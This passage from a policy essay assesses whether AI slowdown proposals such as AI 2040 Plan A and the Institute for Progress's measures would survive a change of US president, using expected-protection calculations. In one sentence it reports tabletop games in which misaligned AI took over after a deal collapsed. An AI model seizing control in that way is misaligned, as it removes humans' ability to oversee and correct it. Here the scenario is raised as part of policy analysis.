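Some proposals assume that executive policy will last. In 2025 the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, advised the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan. Its *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* predicted that the plan would guide policy "for years to come". AEI's *The AI Action Plan* (2025) called the finished plan an "executive-led strategy with minimal reliance on Congress", and within a year Trump was intervening in the release of models. Three other proposals are more detailed and depend on the president to different degrees.

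#### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a year-by-year scenario in which the US and China agree to slow AI down, with inspections, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to the project's announcement, it would otherwise have arrived in 2030, and the delay depends on "decisive action on the part of the US and Chinese governments". Kokotajlo said more bluntly on a Lawfare podcast that the scenario "assumes the government does what we recommend that they do". Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, credits the offer to China to a "hypothetical wise statesman president" in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

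If the president who takes office in 2029 rejects the plan, it never starts. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that even a willing president could not carry it out alone. Companies own the data centres, Congress controls the funding, courts hear the property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

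A later president could also end the deal. Friedman cites the authors' own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A deal made in 2029 would face new presidential terms in 2033 and 2037. If those were the only threats, it would need about a 72% chance of surviving each one to have a 52% chance of lasting the ten years. China could end the deal too, so the chance of surviving each term would have to be higher.

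By the calculation at the start of this section, an adopted deal gives about 7.3 expected years of protection if the 48% risk is spread evenly over the ten years. Multiplying by the chance of adoption leaves between 0.4 and 1.5 years. The low chance of adoption reduces Plan A's expected protection more than the risk of a later reversal does.

But a reversal could do more harm than the calculation allows for. Chip production would continue during a slowdown, and Kokotajlo thinks a race that resumed later could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In roughly two games that began with a version of the deal, a new US administration "let off the brakes", and misaligned AI then took over. Kokotajlo says that in one of them the players had made little progress on safety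 by then because they had restricted computing power without requiring openness about research. The games reflect what the players found plausible, which is weak evidence of what a real president would do.

The proposal deals with the danger in two ways. It would limit the slowdown to about a decade, partly because of doubts that a longer one would hold, and Kokotajlo would consider a shorter pause if the next administration had already signalled that it didn't want one. It would also make new data centres easy to destroy if the deal collapsed, by giving the rival country a kill switch or by building them in third countries. A president who left the deal would then lose the computing power gained under it. This addresses the problem of promises that stop being worth keeping, because it reduces what a government gains by breaking its word. Friedman replies that such vulnerable data centres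 could tempt a government to strike first or to destroy them in a false alarm.

Parts of the plan might be worth having without the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who considers the plan "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation". Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the US regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. That order would provide some protection at once and give China more reason to take the offer seriously.

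#### The Institute for Progress's 23 measures

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary. In response, the Institute for Progress proposed 23 preparatory measures. It chose measures that would cost little or bring other benefits even if the feared acceleration never happened, and it tried to avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse.

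Eight of the 23 measures name Congress. They include a transparency law and a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, more than eight times its current budget. Most of the others fall to executive agencies alone. The institute wants the Commerce Department to lead on frontier AI, "with its primacy clarified in future executive orders", and the White House to direct intelligence work on Chinese AI through "a classified national security memorandum".

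A new president could withdraw both documents in a day, and outsiders might not learn that the classified one had been withdrawn. But much of the plan would survive. Prototypes of devices for verifying what a data centre is doing would still exist, as would any published guidelines. Almost any president would want intelligence on Chinese AI. The plan also costs little, which gives a successor less reason to attack it.

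The plan's weak point is the slowdown, which would still depend on the president in office at the time choosing to act. CAISI would write guidelines that set risk thresholds in advance, and crossing one would prompt the government to consider shifting companies' resources from automated research to safety work and wider use of AI. In response to Plan A, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, similarly proposed that people who disagree about AI's risks agree now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them all more open to a pause. Mowshowitz liked the idea but asked who would make such an agreement and why anyone should expect them to honour it, since AI developers had already passed several supposed red lines with little hesitation.

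#### A chip registry and a retrofit

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh proposes that a joint committee of Congress investigate advanced AI. One of his reasons is that Congress has more continuity than the executive branch, whose aims and expertise can change completely after a presidential election. The committee could hold hearings and demand documents from companies.

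Yet Marsh gives the technical work to the executive, because Congress is slow. Officials would build a registry of where advanced chips are and who owns them. They would also prepare equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. For the domestic part of the registry, Marsh suggests using section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department also relied on for Biden's reporting rule.

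If the next president stopped the work, the registry would go out of date as companies bought and moved chips. That would hurt any later agreement with China, since each side would suspect the other of hiding chips. The retrofit equipment would keep more of its value, because engineers could return to a finished design years later. But installing it would take a few thousand trained people, who would find other jobs.

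### Reducing the dependence

A plan can depend less on the next president if officials finish one-off tasks before that president takes office. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which predates Order 14110, remains in effect. A plan that starts now would treat January 2029 as the deadline for test methods, guidelines and prototypes. This approach doesn't protect duties that have to continue, such as reporting or inspection.

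Some continuing duties may survive a revocation if they are built into hardware. Kokotajlo suggests requiring new data centres to include monitoring equipment, which he estimates would add 0.1 to 1% to their cost, after an initial outlay of a few billion dollars. After some years, companies would include the equipment as standard practice. A later president who dropped the requirement would have little reason to order the equipment removed, but someone would still have to read the monitors.

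Gaikwad and colleagues offer a useful test, called "handoff", for duties that need legal force. A plan should name who will carry out each commitment, by when, and which later statute, budget line, agency rule or contract clause will enforce it. Biden's order partly passed this test because it told the Commerce Department to write rules on foreign cloud customers, but the department never finished them. Naming a means of enforcement only helps if someone has the time and votes to create it.

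Contracts take less time to make than statutes. The Institute for Progress proposes that CAISI sign contracts directly with AI companies, for instance to subsidise computing power for safety research. A signed contract binds the company whoever is president. But the government can usually end its contracts early if it pays the costs. The two sides can also agree to weaken the terms, as CAISI and the companies may have done when they renegotiated their testing agreements. And contracts can't bind a developer that doesn't want the government's money.

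Spreading the work across governments protects against the shared failures described above if each government can do the whole job. Britain's institute can keep testing models if the American one stops, though it may lose access to US classified information. The European Commission can receive notices of large training runs. But neither can order an American company to stop a training run in Texas, so some functions have no foreign backup.

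Bipartisan support has the largest effect in the calculation because it raises several terms at once. If it lowers the chance that the other party would revoke an order from 0.9 to 0.4, the order's chance of surviving rises from 0.55 to 0.8, and the order gives an extra year of protection. It would also make a statute more likely to pass and a later president more likely to enforce it.

Such support requires concessions, and in Congress the most likely one is pre-emption of state laws. Suppose a bargain creates a federal statute but ends the state laws. Without the bargain, the order and a state law both fail after the election with probability 0.45 × 0.3, or about 0.14. With it, the order and the statute both fail with probability 0.11 if their failures are independent, but 0.24 if the statute fails only when the order does. A federal law could do things that no state can, which might justify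 the extra risk. But a planner who accepts the bargain should want a way to enforce the statute that doesn't depend on the president, such as a right for injured people to sue.
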